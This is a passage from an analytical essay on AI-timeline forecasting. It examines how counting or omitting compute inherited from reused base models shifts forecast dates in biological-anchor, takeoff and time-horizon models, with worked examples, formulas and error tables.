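The bonus would be larger for the long-horizon and evolution anchors, because developers would hit the spending ceiling long before reaching them. Spending would then grow only as fast as GDP, which Cotra assumes grows 3% a year. Effective compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, the bonus at α = 1 would rise to about 2.3, and the date would come about 17 months earlier. That shift is still small for anchors that developers may not reach this century.

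For the lifetime anchor, the right measure of supply depends on what is compared to a newborn. On Cotra's reading, researchers build some innate knowledge into a fresh model and then train it, so supply should be in from-scratch equivalents, as for the other anchors. But someone might instead compare a downloaded base model to a newborn, with its pretraining in the role of evolution. The 10²⁴ FLOP would then be the compute a developer has to add to the base model, and the right supply would be own-run compute. Adding the base model's pretraining compute to the supply would count compute that the requirement excludes.

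Taken at face value, that reading has already failed. Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2, 18 times the lifetime figure, and Composer 2 didn't transform the economy. The reading can hold only with an allowance like Cotra's thousandfold increase.

Inherited compute also matters when Cotra rules out amounts of compute that companies could already afford. In 2020 Cotra assigned almost no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. A forecaster who repeats this step today has to convert the compute of existing models into 2020 terms and include what those models inherited. Otherwise the forecaster will underestimate how much compute developers have already tested. If the test case were DeepSeek-R1, for example, counting only the compute of its own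 training run would make the estimate about 20 times too low. Leaving out inherited compute makes no difference if the largest model so far was trained from scratch.

### The error that mattered more

By 2026 Alexander thought Cotra's median of 2052 was about twenty years too late, and he used a 2025 review by John Crox to find out why. Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 may be a mistake, because Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, and 3.6 is also the retrospective's figure for the observed growth in physical compute alone. Both figures are far below the actual growth rate of effective compute.

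Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices were close. Some of the difference arose because the models did not include the growing length of training runs, but the biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured about 200%, or a tripling each year.

Cotra had warned that this input had received the least attention of the model's four main components. The main evidence for it was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. The study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a simple benchmark than on a transformative task that nobody has yet attempted.

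Alexander argues that the adjustment should have been in the opposite direction. By 2012 researchers had already found many of the easy improvments for a task like AlexNet's, whereas the frontier of AI still had a lot of room to improve. But even without the adjustment, a 16-month halving time gives only about 1.7-fold progress a year, so much of the error came from the choice of study.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved from Davidson's original median of 2043 to 2030. The medium-horizon anchor gives a similar date. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020, they were 243 times as efficient by 2025, not four times. Cotra's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 then becomes about 10²⁹ in 2020 terms. If that supply grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches 3 × 10³⁴ in 5.3 years, also in 2030. The close match is partly luck, because Davidson's model has a different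 structure.

Reuse is too small to explain an error of this size. By 2025 the efficiency multiplier alone was 60 times higher than Cotra had assumed, while the reuse bonus in the example is at most a factor of 1.68. At 10.7-fold growth the bonus is only 1.10, even when α is 1, and including it in the medium-horizon anchor moves the date by about two weeks.

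## Entering inherited compute in effective-compute models

Biological anchors base the compute requirement on brains and evolution, so the compute of existing AI models barely affects it. Most later forecasts also measure supply as physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but they set the requirement in different ways. Some still base it on the brain or a scaling law. Others infer it from how fast recent models have improved, and if they miscount those models' compute, the mistake affects the requirement as well as the supply.

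### Requirements taken from outside

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the AI Futures Project's own alternative, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE set the requirement much as Cotra did. Both add a feedback loop that Cotra left out. They split software and chip research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. People and AI together then raise software efficiency, though each further improvement is harder to find. Effective compute is still C(t) × S(t).

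This product has no separate term for a reused base or for reinforcement learning, so whether inherited compute is counted depends on what the forecaster enters as C(t). If the requirement is the compute needed to train a model from scratch, as Cotra's is, then C(t) should be a from-scratch equivalent. The choice matters a little more here than in biological anchors because of the feedback loop. If the forecaster leaves out inherited compute, AI takes over research tasks too late in the model, which also slows the growth of S(t).

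With Davidson's settings, the takeoff model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people) in 2040. The AI Futures Project says that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, which fits Crox's recalculation. It also says that GATE's median settings give 2034.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives its compute requirement from a scaling law. Epoch AI asks how much text a human judge would have to read before reliably telling a model's work from an expert's. The better a model predicts text, the more the judge has to read. In a poll, Epoch AI's staff said a transformative model would have to fool the judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range based on the length of scientific papers. The staff also guessed that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so a model that can fool a person for 10,000 tokens has to fool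 an ideal judge for only about 190. The scaling law gives the compute at which a model predicts text that well.

On the supply side, Epoch AI starts in 2023 with $61 million and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The default settings give a median date of 2029.

Neither the compute requirement nor the compute supply includes reuse or reinforcement learning. The requirement is an amount of from-scratch pretraining, while the supply is the compute used in a model's own training run, so a forecaster has to multiply the supply by a reuse bonus to make the two comparable. Reinforcement learning enters only indirectly, in that Epoch AI calls the requirement a soft upper bound because developers may find a way to get good reasoning that takes less compute than training large models to imitate people.

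Existing models affect the requirement in two ways. Epoch AI adjusts it for the fact that runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. A second adjustment turns the upper bound into a central estimate by moving every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The largest run at the time was also about 10²⁵ FLOP. If that run had inherited three times its own compute, as the toy model did, a matching reference point would be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the second adjustment would give a requirement 4^(2/7), or about 1.5, times as high. This fourfold miscount changes the requirement fourfold in a model whose requirement is calibrated to existing systems.

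### Requirements calibrated to existing models

The AI Futures Project thinks recent trends in AI performance are better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. Its model relies on METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model's main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff.

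In the AI Futures Model, effective compute at time t is the training compute that developers would need to match that year's best models using today's training process. This is a from-scratch equivalent with today's methods, so in principle it includes whatever the best models inherited. To project it, the forecasters use

E(t) = C_train(t) × S(t)

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

C_train(t) is training compute, assumed to be a fixed share of a company's total compute. Research effort combines experiments, coding work by people and AI, and skill at choosing experiments. β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The equations do not distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning, or a new base model from an old one.

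The calibration works roughly like this.

1. Measure how fast time horizons are growing. Suppose they double every four months, or three times a year.
2. Estimate how fast effective compute is growing. Suppose it grows tenfold a year, so that each tenfold increase goes with three doublings.
3. Guess the time horizon of an automated coder, and count the doublings between the best current model and that horizon. Suppose there are nine.
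4. Convert the doublings back into compute. Nine doublings take three tenfold increases, so the requirement is 1,000 times today's effective compute.

The real model also allows for doublings that get easier as horizons lengthen, and for AI that speeds up research, so it can give a very different date from a straight-line extrapolation.

The forecasters have revised these inputs several times. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he requires for an automated coder, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model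 capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, public models would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, in 22 months. Their 80% horizon is shorter and would take longer to reach that length.

In August 2026 the group changed how it sets the requirement. It was unsure which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards, so it added two other anchors. These are the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Each forecaster now weights the three methods. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift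 of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

That short calculation uses no compute figure, so inherited compute cannot bias it. But the full model uses the uplift trend to find how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then finds the date from projected compute. The compute series matters for that second step, and as of August the forecasters had not updated it since the previous December. One of them noted that the series did not account precisely for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", in which developers had put off improvements to pretraining that they could now make quickly.

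The August version also simulates the leading developer's training run, because developers have to train a model before they can benefit from better software. This slows the predicted takeoff somewhat. A forecaster could add reuse explicitly in this simulation, since a developer who can apply a new method by continuing from an old base may not need to wait for a full new run.

### Why a constant ratio cancels and a changing one does not

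Suppose the from-scratch equivalent of each new model is always m times its own-run compute. As in the toy forecast, a forecaster who uses own-run compute for both the supply and the calibrated requirement gets the right date, because both are too low by a factor of m. The forecaster doesn't need to know m, or even that developers reuse models.

The error stops cancelling when m changes. In the example below, earlier compute counts in full. In year 0 a developer post-trains an old base. In year 1 the developer either post-trains a larger base or starts a new pretraining run, and the two choices produce equally capable models. Methods in year 1 are five times as efficient as in year 0, and for simplicity this applies to inherited compute too.

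| | Year 0 | Year 1, reusing a base | Year 1, new pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited compute | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Own-run compute | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Efficiency multiplier | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Effective compute using own-run compute | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Effective compute using from-scratch equivalent | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The requirement is 1,000 times the year-0 figure, or 2,000 in own-run terms and 10,000 in from-scratch terms. After year 1, effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the developer keeps reusing bases, own-run effective compute grows from 20 in year 1 to 2,000 in year 3, and from-scratch effective compute grows from 100 to 10,000, so the requirement is met in year 3 under both counts.

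If the developer switches to a new pretraining run, the from-scratch count still gives year 3. The own-run count has reached 100, a factor of 20 below its requirement of 2,000, and gives year 2.3. This second forecast is about eight months too early because the forecaster treated the end of reuse as a fivefold gain in compute.

Recalibrating in year 1 can make the forecast worse. By then, time horizons have doubled three times, as expected, and six doublings remain. But recorded effective compute rose 50-fold over the year, so three doublings seem to need a 50-fold increase and six seem to need a 2,500-fold increase. The requirement becomes 250,000. If recorded compute now grows tenfold a year, reaching that figure takes 3.4 years, which puts the forecast date at year 4.4, 1.4 years too late. The same switch makes the forecast too early if the forecaster calibrated before the switch, and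 too late if they measured growth across it.

A forecaster who recalibrates only the level, by asking how far the year-1 model is from the milestone, gets the right answer because that model's own-run compute equals its from-scratch equivalent. The error in the growth rate would also cancel if recorded compute kept growing 50-fold a year, but that growth won't continue, because a developer can stop using an old base only once.

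The August version of the AI Futures Model depends on both the level and the growth rate of effective compute. Its forecasters measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and assume that the index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. They calibrate this relationship by matching today's effective compute to 161 points and its current growth to 15 points a year. If effective compute is growing tenfold a year, each tenfold increase adds 15 points. If the forecaster's compute record shows 50-fold growth in a year because a developer has just switched to a new base, a tenfold increase appears to add only about 9 points.

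The forecasters have already corrected for one jump of this kind. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that coding uplift had been doubling about every two months, but the surveys covered the release of Mythos, which scored well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Adjusting for this lengthened the estimated doubling time to about 3.5 months. If Truell is right about the size of Mythos, some of the jump probably came from a new, larger base model. The correction keeps the forecasters from projecting a one-time gain as if it would repeat every few months.

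### Assigning compute to years instead of models

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by estimating a developer's total compute each year instead of assigning compute to each model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They convert the spending into FLOP using guesses about chips, chip prices and how fully OpenAI used its chips. The series includes training and experiments but excludes the compute used to serve users. If OpenAI pretrained a base model in 2023 and post-trained it again in 2024 and 2025, the pretraining would count once, in 2023.

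Their model makes time horizon depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, and makes algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. If growth in compute halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

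The forecast combines this with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than 2029 as the trend alone would suggest. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. These dates assume that time horizons double every seven months, but METR's latest doubling time is about half that. The model also assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress and that extra labour doesn't speed it up, so it rules out the case where AI researchers keep speeding up software progress without more chips.

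Counting compute by year works for a company that trains its own base models. For Cursor, it would leave out all the compute Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so Cursor would seem to get unusually good models from its own compute.

The method also requires the split of research compute between training and experiments to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues give a correction for when it changes. In one of their checks, training takes a tenth of research compute. If total research compute grows fourfold in a year, and the growth factor for training is twice that for experiments, then with their estimates of the other inputs, time horizons would grow about a fifth faster than the simple formula predicts. A developer who stops post-training an old base and launches a large pretraining run shifts the split toward training in this way. The switch therefore still causes an error, but a smaller one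 than the fivefold miscount in the example.

To check that compute has a steady effect, Whitfill and colleagues compare different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, and find that tenfold more training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Meta had trained the Llama models on the same amount of text whatever their size, which wastes some compute. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that would reach the same prediction error under a standard scaling law. This raised the share of variation explained from 0.906 to 0.949. The adjusted figure is close to a from-scratch equivalent, although they made the adjustment to correct for inefficient training, not reuse.

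They also estimate algorithmic progress, at about 3.5× a year, using Epoch AI's compute figures for individual models. They calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the growth in time horizons, then subtract the growth in recorded compute. Any growth missing from the compute figures therefore appears as algorithmic progress. If reuse had doubled the ratio of from-scratch equivalent to recorded compute between 2019 and 2025, the true rate would be about 3.2× a year. This correction is small compared with their range of about 2× to 37×.

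### Pretraining loss as a measure of what a base is worth

A forecaster could also measure the base model directly instead of using compute records. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when predicting the next token of text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use it to set common limits on how far they push their models before they can understand and monitor them better.

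Loss is attractive for counting inherited compute because it depends on all of a base model's pretraining, no matter who did it or when. If Cursor measured Kimi K2.5's loss after continuing its pretraining, the result would reflect both Moonshot's compute and Cursor's, with no need to estimate α. Training that the model had since forgotten would not count. To convert the loss into a from-scratch equivalent, the forecaster would need a scaling curve for fresh models trained with the same methods and data, and could then read off the compute that gives the same loss.

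Differences in training data are the main obstacle. Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, because they had trained the models on different data. OpenAI's test set comes from its own code, so a base model trained on more code may score better without being worth more compute in general. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for the change. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

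Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, calculated the sevenfold speedup by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out its internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still has room to improve.

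Forecasters most need to know whether the fast rate will last. The LessWrong writer gw thinks it most likely came from a backlog. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used spare computing capacity for a series of larger runs. gw objects that METR should have included this explanation in its analysis. If gw is right, OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 improving models mostly through post-training and then returned to large pretraining runs, much like the developer in the example. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth in compute or loss across early 2026 would then be projecting a one-time catch-up.

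According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indexes, one of them ECI, show no such break. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, so better prediction doesn't lead to proportionally better results. In the example, too, capability stays on trend while recorded compute jumps, but that jump is only an accounting error, whereas a fall in loss is a real improvement in the base model. If finished models have so far gained little from that improvement, the benefit may come later, when developers have had time to post-train the new base models well.

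### What pretraining loss leaves out

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The comparisons Kaplan used to show this, scored on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

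| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit Epoch AI's view that OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, but two bases that OpenAI pretrained separately could also have the same loss. If o1 did inherit GPT-4o's base, loss measures the inherited part well but not what OpenAI added. GPT-4.5 has a better base than o3 but is less capable, so a forecaster who ranked models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

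Kaplan's other two objections concern limits on AI development. Developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. If companies adopted a limit, both effects would also make loss a worse guide for forecasters, because published losses might stop reflecting the quality of the base models and more of each model's capability would come from training that loss cannot measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, makes a similar point about gaming. It notes that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, though its loss on ordinary text would be poor.

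Open models provide a rough estimate of how much loss leaves out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose bases predict text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose over time, at about 52% of the rate of the best open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. On this evidence, about half of recent progress in open models has come from sources other than a better base. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading closed models.

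That share is unlikely to be constant, because developers scale up reinforcement learning at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from the same scaling of reinforcement learning a year later, not from AI coding agents, which many people credit. If so, a growth rate calibrated to the best model at each date combines OpenAI's one-time gain with Anthropic's, and it will overstate future progress once every leading developer has scaled up reinforcement learning.

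## Working out whether a forecast comes out too early or too late

A miscount of inherited compute matters to a forecast only if it moves the date. The faster effective compute is growing, the less the date moves, because growth makes up for a given shortfall sooner.

### Turning a miscount into years

Suppose effective compute is now E and grows by a factor of g each year. It reaches the requirement R after T years, where E × g^T = R. Taking logarithms gives

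T = ln(R/E) / ln g

If the forecaster's figure for the supply is M times too small, the gap R/E looks M times too large, and the date comes out too late by

shift = ln M / ln g years

If the requirement is M times too small, the date comes out too early by ln M / ln g years. If the supply is too small by a factor of M_S and the requirement by a factor of M_R, the two errors partly offset each other, and the date is late by ln(M_S/M_R) / ln g years. A negative result means the date is early.

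The toy forecast's mixed count, with 4 units on one side and 1 on the other, shifts its date by ln 4 / ln 10, or about 0.6 years. The formula doesn't include the remaining gap, so the same mistake moves a distant date as far as a near one if growth stays the same.

The LessWrong post *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts newer data into Davidson's takeoff model, which allows a check of the formula against a full simulation. The post cut the model's requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP in 2022 terms, a factor of 5,000, and the date of full economic automation moved eight years earlier, from 2040 to 2032. Effective compute in the original model grew about 2.5-fold a year at first, and at that rate the formula gives a shift of 9.3 years. The simulation's smaller shift is plausible because AI speeds up research in the simulation as the date approaches.

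The formula is less accurate when growth changes a lot along the way. With Epoch AI's growth figures, about 12-fold a year, the forecast date moved to late 2034 under the old requirement and late 2028 under the new one. The lower requirement therefore brought the date forward by six years, although the formula gives 3.4 years at 12-fold growth. A six-year difference from a 5,000-fold cut in the requirement implies growth of only about 4.1-fold a year. The post entered the new figures conservatively, and Davidson's model caps the share of the world's chips that one training run can use, so growth slows once a run reaches the cap. The value of g should therefore be the average growth between the two dates being compared, which may be far below today's.

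### Inherited compute missing from the supply

Forecasts come out too late if they take the requirement from the brain or a scaling law and the supply from what a developer can buy, because only the supply figure leaves out reused compute. With yearly runs, 4.2-fold annual growth and a reuse efficiency of 1, the reuse bonus approaches 1.3, and the formula gives a delay of about two months. If developers build on the previous model every four months, the bonus is about 2.6 and the delay is eight months.

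Redwood Research expects faster algorithmic progress to shorten training runs, because a long run misses the improvements that researchers find during it. Shorter runs make the four-month case more likely. But the figure of 2.6 holds only if every run is also as large as the yearly trend predicts for its date.

Both delays account only for growth in physical compute. If software efficiency also triples each year while physical compute grows 3.6-fold, effective compute grows 10.8-fold, and the delay for yearly runs is only about two weeks, as it was for the medium-horizon anchor.

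If compute doubles from each run to the next, the bonus at full reuse efficiency is a factor of 2. Growth supplies the same factor in one run, so a forecast that leaves out reuse comes out too late by one interval between runs. The delay is shorter than one interval if compute grows faster, and longer if it grows more slowly.

### What a slowdown changes

In Barnett's slowest case, where only the chips improve and compute grows 1.3-fold a year, the bonus approaches a limit of about 4, which equals more than five years of growth. But the bonus builds up slowly, so the delay depends on how far away the requirement is.

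Suppose a developer has been reusing each model in full while compute grew 4.2-fold a year, and growth then drops to 1.3-fold a year. The table compares a forecaster who counts only each run's own compute with one who also counts the compute it inherits.

| Requirement, as a multiple of the latest run's own compute | Years, own-run compute only | Years, with inherited compute | Own-run forecast too late by |
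|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 years |
| 100 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 5.5 years |

A slowdown this severe would break sharply from present trends. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, power would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and computing capacity would grow even faster because newer chips use less energy per operation.

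A milder slowdown is likely. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but run length may stop growing around May 2027 (90% range August 2025 to September 2029). Run length now grows 1.4-fold a year, so without that growth, the current fivefold yearly growth in training compute would fall to 3.6-fold. Chip supply is another limit, as Epoch AI's figures show that growth in the computing power of newly sold chips fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. The takeoff update projects that growth in physical compute will fall to 2.5-fold a year by 2030 because of cost. At that rate, and with no software progress, leaving out yearly reuse would make a forecast about seven months too late. If software efficiency tripled each year, the forecast would be less than a month too late.

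Whether software keeps improving therefore matters more than exactly how much chip progress slows. If hardware grows 1.3-fold a year, threefold annual software progress cuts the delay from over five years to less than three months. But software progress might slow along with compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but they can account for less than 100-fold of that at small scale. Much of the rest comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, so a developer who stops making runs larger stops getting further gains from them. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with 1.3-fold hardware growth, that would roughly double effective compute each year, and leaving out reuse would delay the forecast by about a year.

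Slow growth in only one kind of training does not make reuse this valuable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI notes that the training compute of leading models grew more slowly than observers had expected over part of that time. A forecaster who estimated r from pretraining alone would have expected a large reuse bonus, even though the models were improving quickly through post-training.

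### A requirement read off a reused model

Leaving inherited compute out of the requirement makes a forecast too early. Suppose a forecaster judges that transformative AI would take 1,000 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, but counts only R1's own training run. The base model R1 was built on took about 20 times as much compute as that run, so the requirement is about 20 times too low. If the supply estimate is based on large pretraining runs, which developers count in full, it has no similar undercount to offset the error. The forecast date is then about two years too early if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, and about 15 months too early if it grows 10.8-fold a year.

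With reasoning models, it is easy to make this mistake by counting only the compute for the latest stage of training, because that stage seems to explain what they can do. Lorica attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. But a developer without a base model as good as GPT-4o's would have to pretrain one before reinforcement learning could have the same effect.

The takeoff update sets its requirement this way but avoids the mistake. It guesses that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, puts those systems at around 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and extrapolates to the 2 × 10³² needed for all tasks. For o1, the post used the price of access to estimate roughly how many parameters the model has, and then how much compute it takes to pretrain a model of that size. If it had recorded only o1's extra training, which Epoch AI guesses was less than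 a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, the starting point and the requirement would both have been at least 11 times lower. At the growth of 4.1 times a year implied by the simulation, the forecast date would have moved at least 1.7 years earlier.

Counting too much inherited compute in the requirement makes the forecast too late, but the possible error is often smaller than from counting too little. Composer 2's lineage compute is a third larger than its own-run compute. Even if the base contributed nothing, using lineage compute would overstate the requirement by only a third, which would delay the forecast by about six weeks if compute grows 10.8-fold a year. The overstatement can be much larger for a model whose own training was small, but such a model usually gets most of its ability from the base, so counting the base in full is nearly right.

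### When the errors cancel

When M_S equals M_R, the logarithm is zero and the date is correct. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calibrates its requirement to existing models, so a constant undercount of those models' compute would not change its forecast date.

Leaving out inherited compute moves the forecast date only if the ratio of from-scratch equivalent to own-run compute changes between the model that sets the requirement and the forecast date. Suppose the ratio is 2.6 today, because developers are building on each model every few months, but 1.3 at the forecast date, because they have gone back to large yearly runs. The forecast then understates the requirement by a factor of 2.6 and the supply by a factor of 1.3, so the date comes out too early by ln 2 / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. That is about six months at 4.2-fold growth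 and three and a half months at 10.8-fold. If reuse becomes more common instead, and the ratio doubles, the date comes out too late by the same amount.

A severe slowdown would make the cancellation even less exact. If compute is growing fivefold a year and is reused yearly when a forecaster calibrates, the ratio is at most 1.25. If growth later fell to 1.3-fold a year and software stopped improving, the ratio could eventually rise to about 4, making the forecast more than four years too late even though the calibration was correct.

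### Growth that exists only on paper

Leaving out teacher models or counting gains twice can make the supply appear to grow faster than it does. Unlike an error in the level of supply, an error in the growth rate builds up each year, so it distorts the forecast more when the requirement is far away.

In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. The table shows how long that gap would take to close at different rates of software progress, assuming hardware compute grows 3.6-fold a year and ignoring any help AI gives research along the way.

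| Software progress a year | Growth in effective compute | Years to close a 10,000× gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.2× | 4.7 |
| 3× | 10.8× | 3.9 |
| 6× | 21.6× | 3.0 |
| 10× | 36× | 2.6 |
| 50× | 180× | 1.8 |
| 60× | 216× | 1.7 |

The 2× and 50× rows are the ends of Ho's 80% range in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and 10× is his best guess. Those two rows differ by almost three years, several times the delay from leaving out yearly reuse at any of these rates. The 60× is a catch-up rate from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. A forecaster who used it for the frontier instead of Ho and colleagues' 6× would get a date about 1.3 years too early.

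Teachers can produce a smaller version of the same error. Suppose software really improves threefold a year, but over two years the contribution of uncounted teachers rises from nothing to as much as the students' own compute. The measured rate is then about 4.2× a year, and a forecaster who extrapolates it predicts that the gap will close in 3.4 years instead of 3.9. The teachers did help, but the forecaster has assumed that they will add another doubling every two years.

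Counting a one-time gain twice raises the estimated level of supply but not its growth rate. If a forecaster counts a tenfold gain from reasoning training both in a general software estimate and separately, the supply is ten times too high. If supply grows 10.8-fold a year, the forecast date is then about a year too early.

Scale-dependent methods could also inflate the growth rate. The 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.5× a year, but Gundlach and colleagues can explain less than 100-fold at small scale, or about 1.5× a year. Combined with hardware growth of 3.6× a year, the faster rate closes the 10,000× gap in 4.2 years and the slower rate in 5.4. If a forecaster's requirement already includes the benefit of running today's methods at larger scale, using the faster rate counts that benefit twice and could make the date up to 1.2 years too early.

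The problem may be much smaller for progress measured inside AI companies. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so the size of their runs changes little between measurements. In his invented example, mixture-of-experts training has a 1.1× advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4× advantage at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows smoothly and compute grows fivefold a year, four months of growth changes it by only about 6%. Davidson was asking whether AI could speed up its own development without more training compute, but his point about measurement also applies to timelines. It applies less well to estimates from public models, which often compare releases years apart.

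### The errors side by side

The table gives shifts in months for three rates of growth in effective compute. The twofold rate represents the slowdown in which software progress mostly stalls, the 4.2-fold rate represents growth in physical compute alone, and the 10.8-fold rate combines threefold software progress with 3.6-fold hardware growth. The reuse rows cover reuse efficiencies from 0.5 to 1.

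| Mistake | Size of the mistake | Forecast is | Months at 2× | Months at 4.2× | Months at 10.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse left out of supply, yearly runs | Bonus at that growth rate | Late | 5–12 | 1–2 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Reuse left out of supply, runs every four months | Bonus at that growth rate | Late | 9–27 | 3–8 | 1–3 |
| Base left out of the requirement only | 1.33× (Composer 2) to 20× (R1) | Early | 5–52 | 2–25 | 1–15 |
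| Reuse left out of both sides, same ratio | Any | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reuse left out of both sides, ratio doubles or halves | 2× | Late if it doubles, early if it halves | 12 | 6 | 3–4 |
| One-time gain counted twice | 3–10× | Early | 19–40 | 9–19 | 6–12 |
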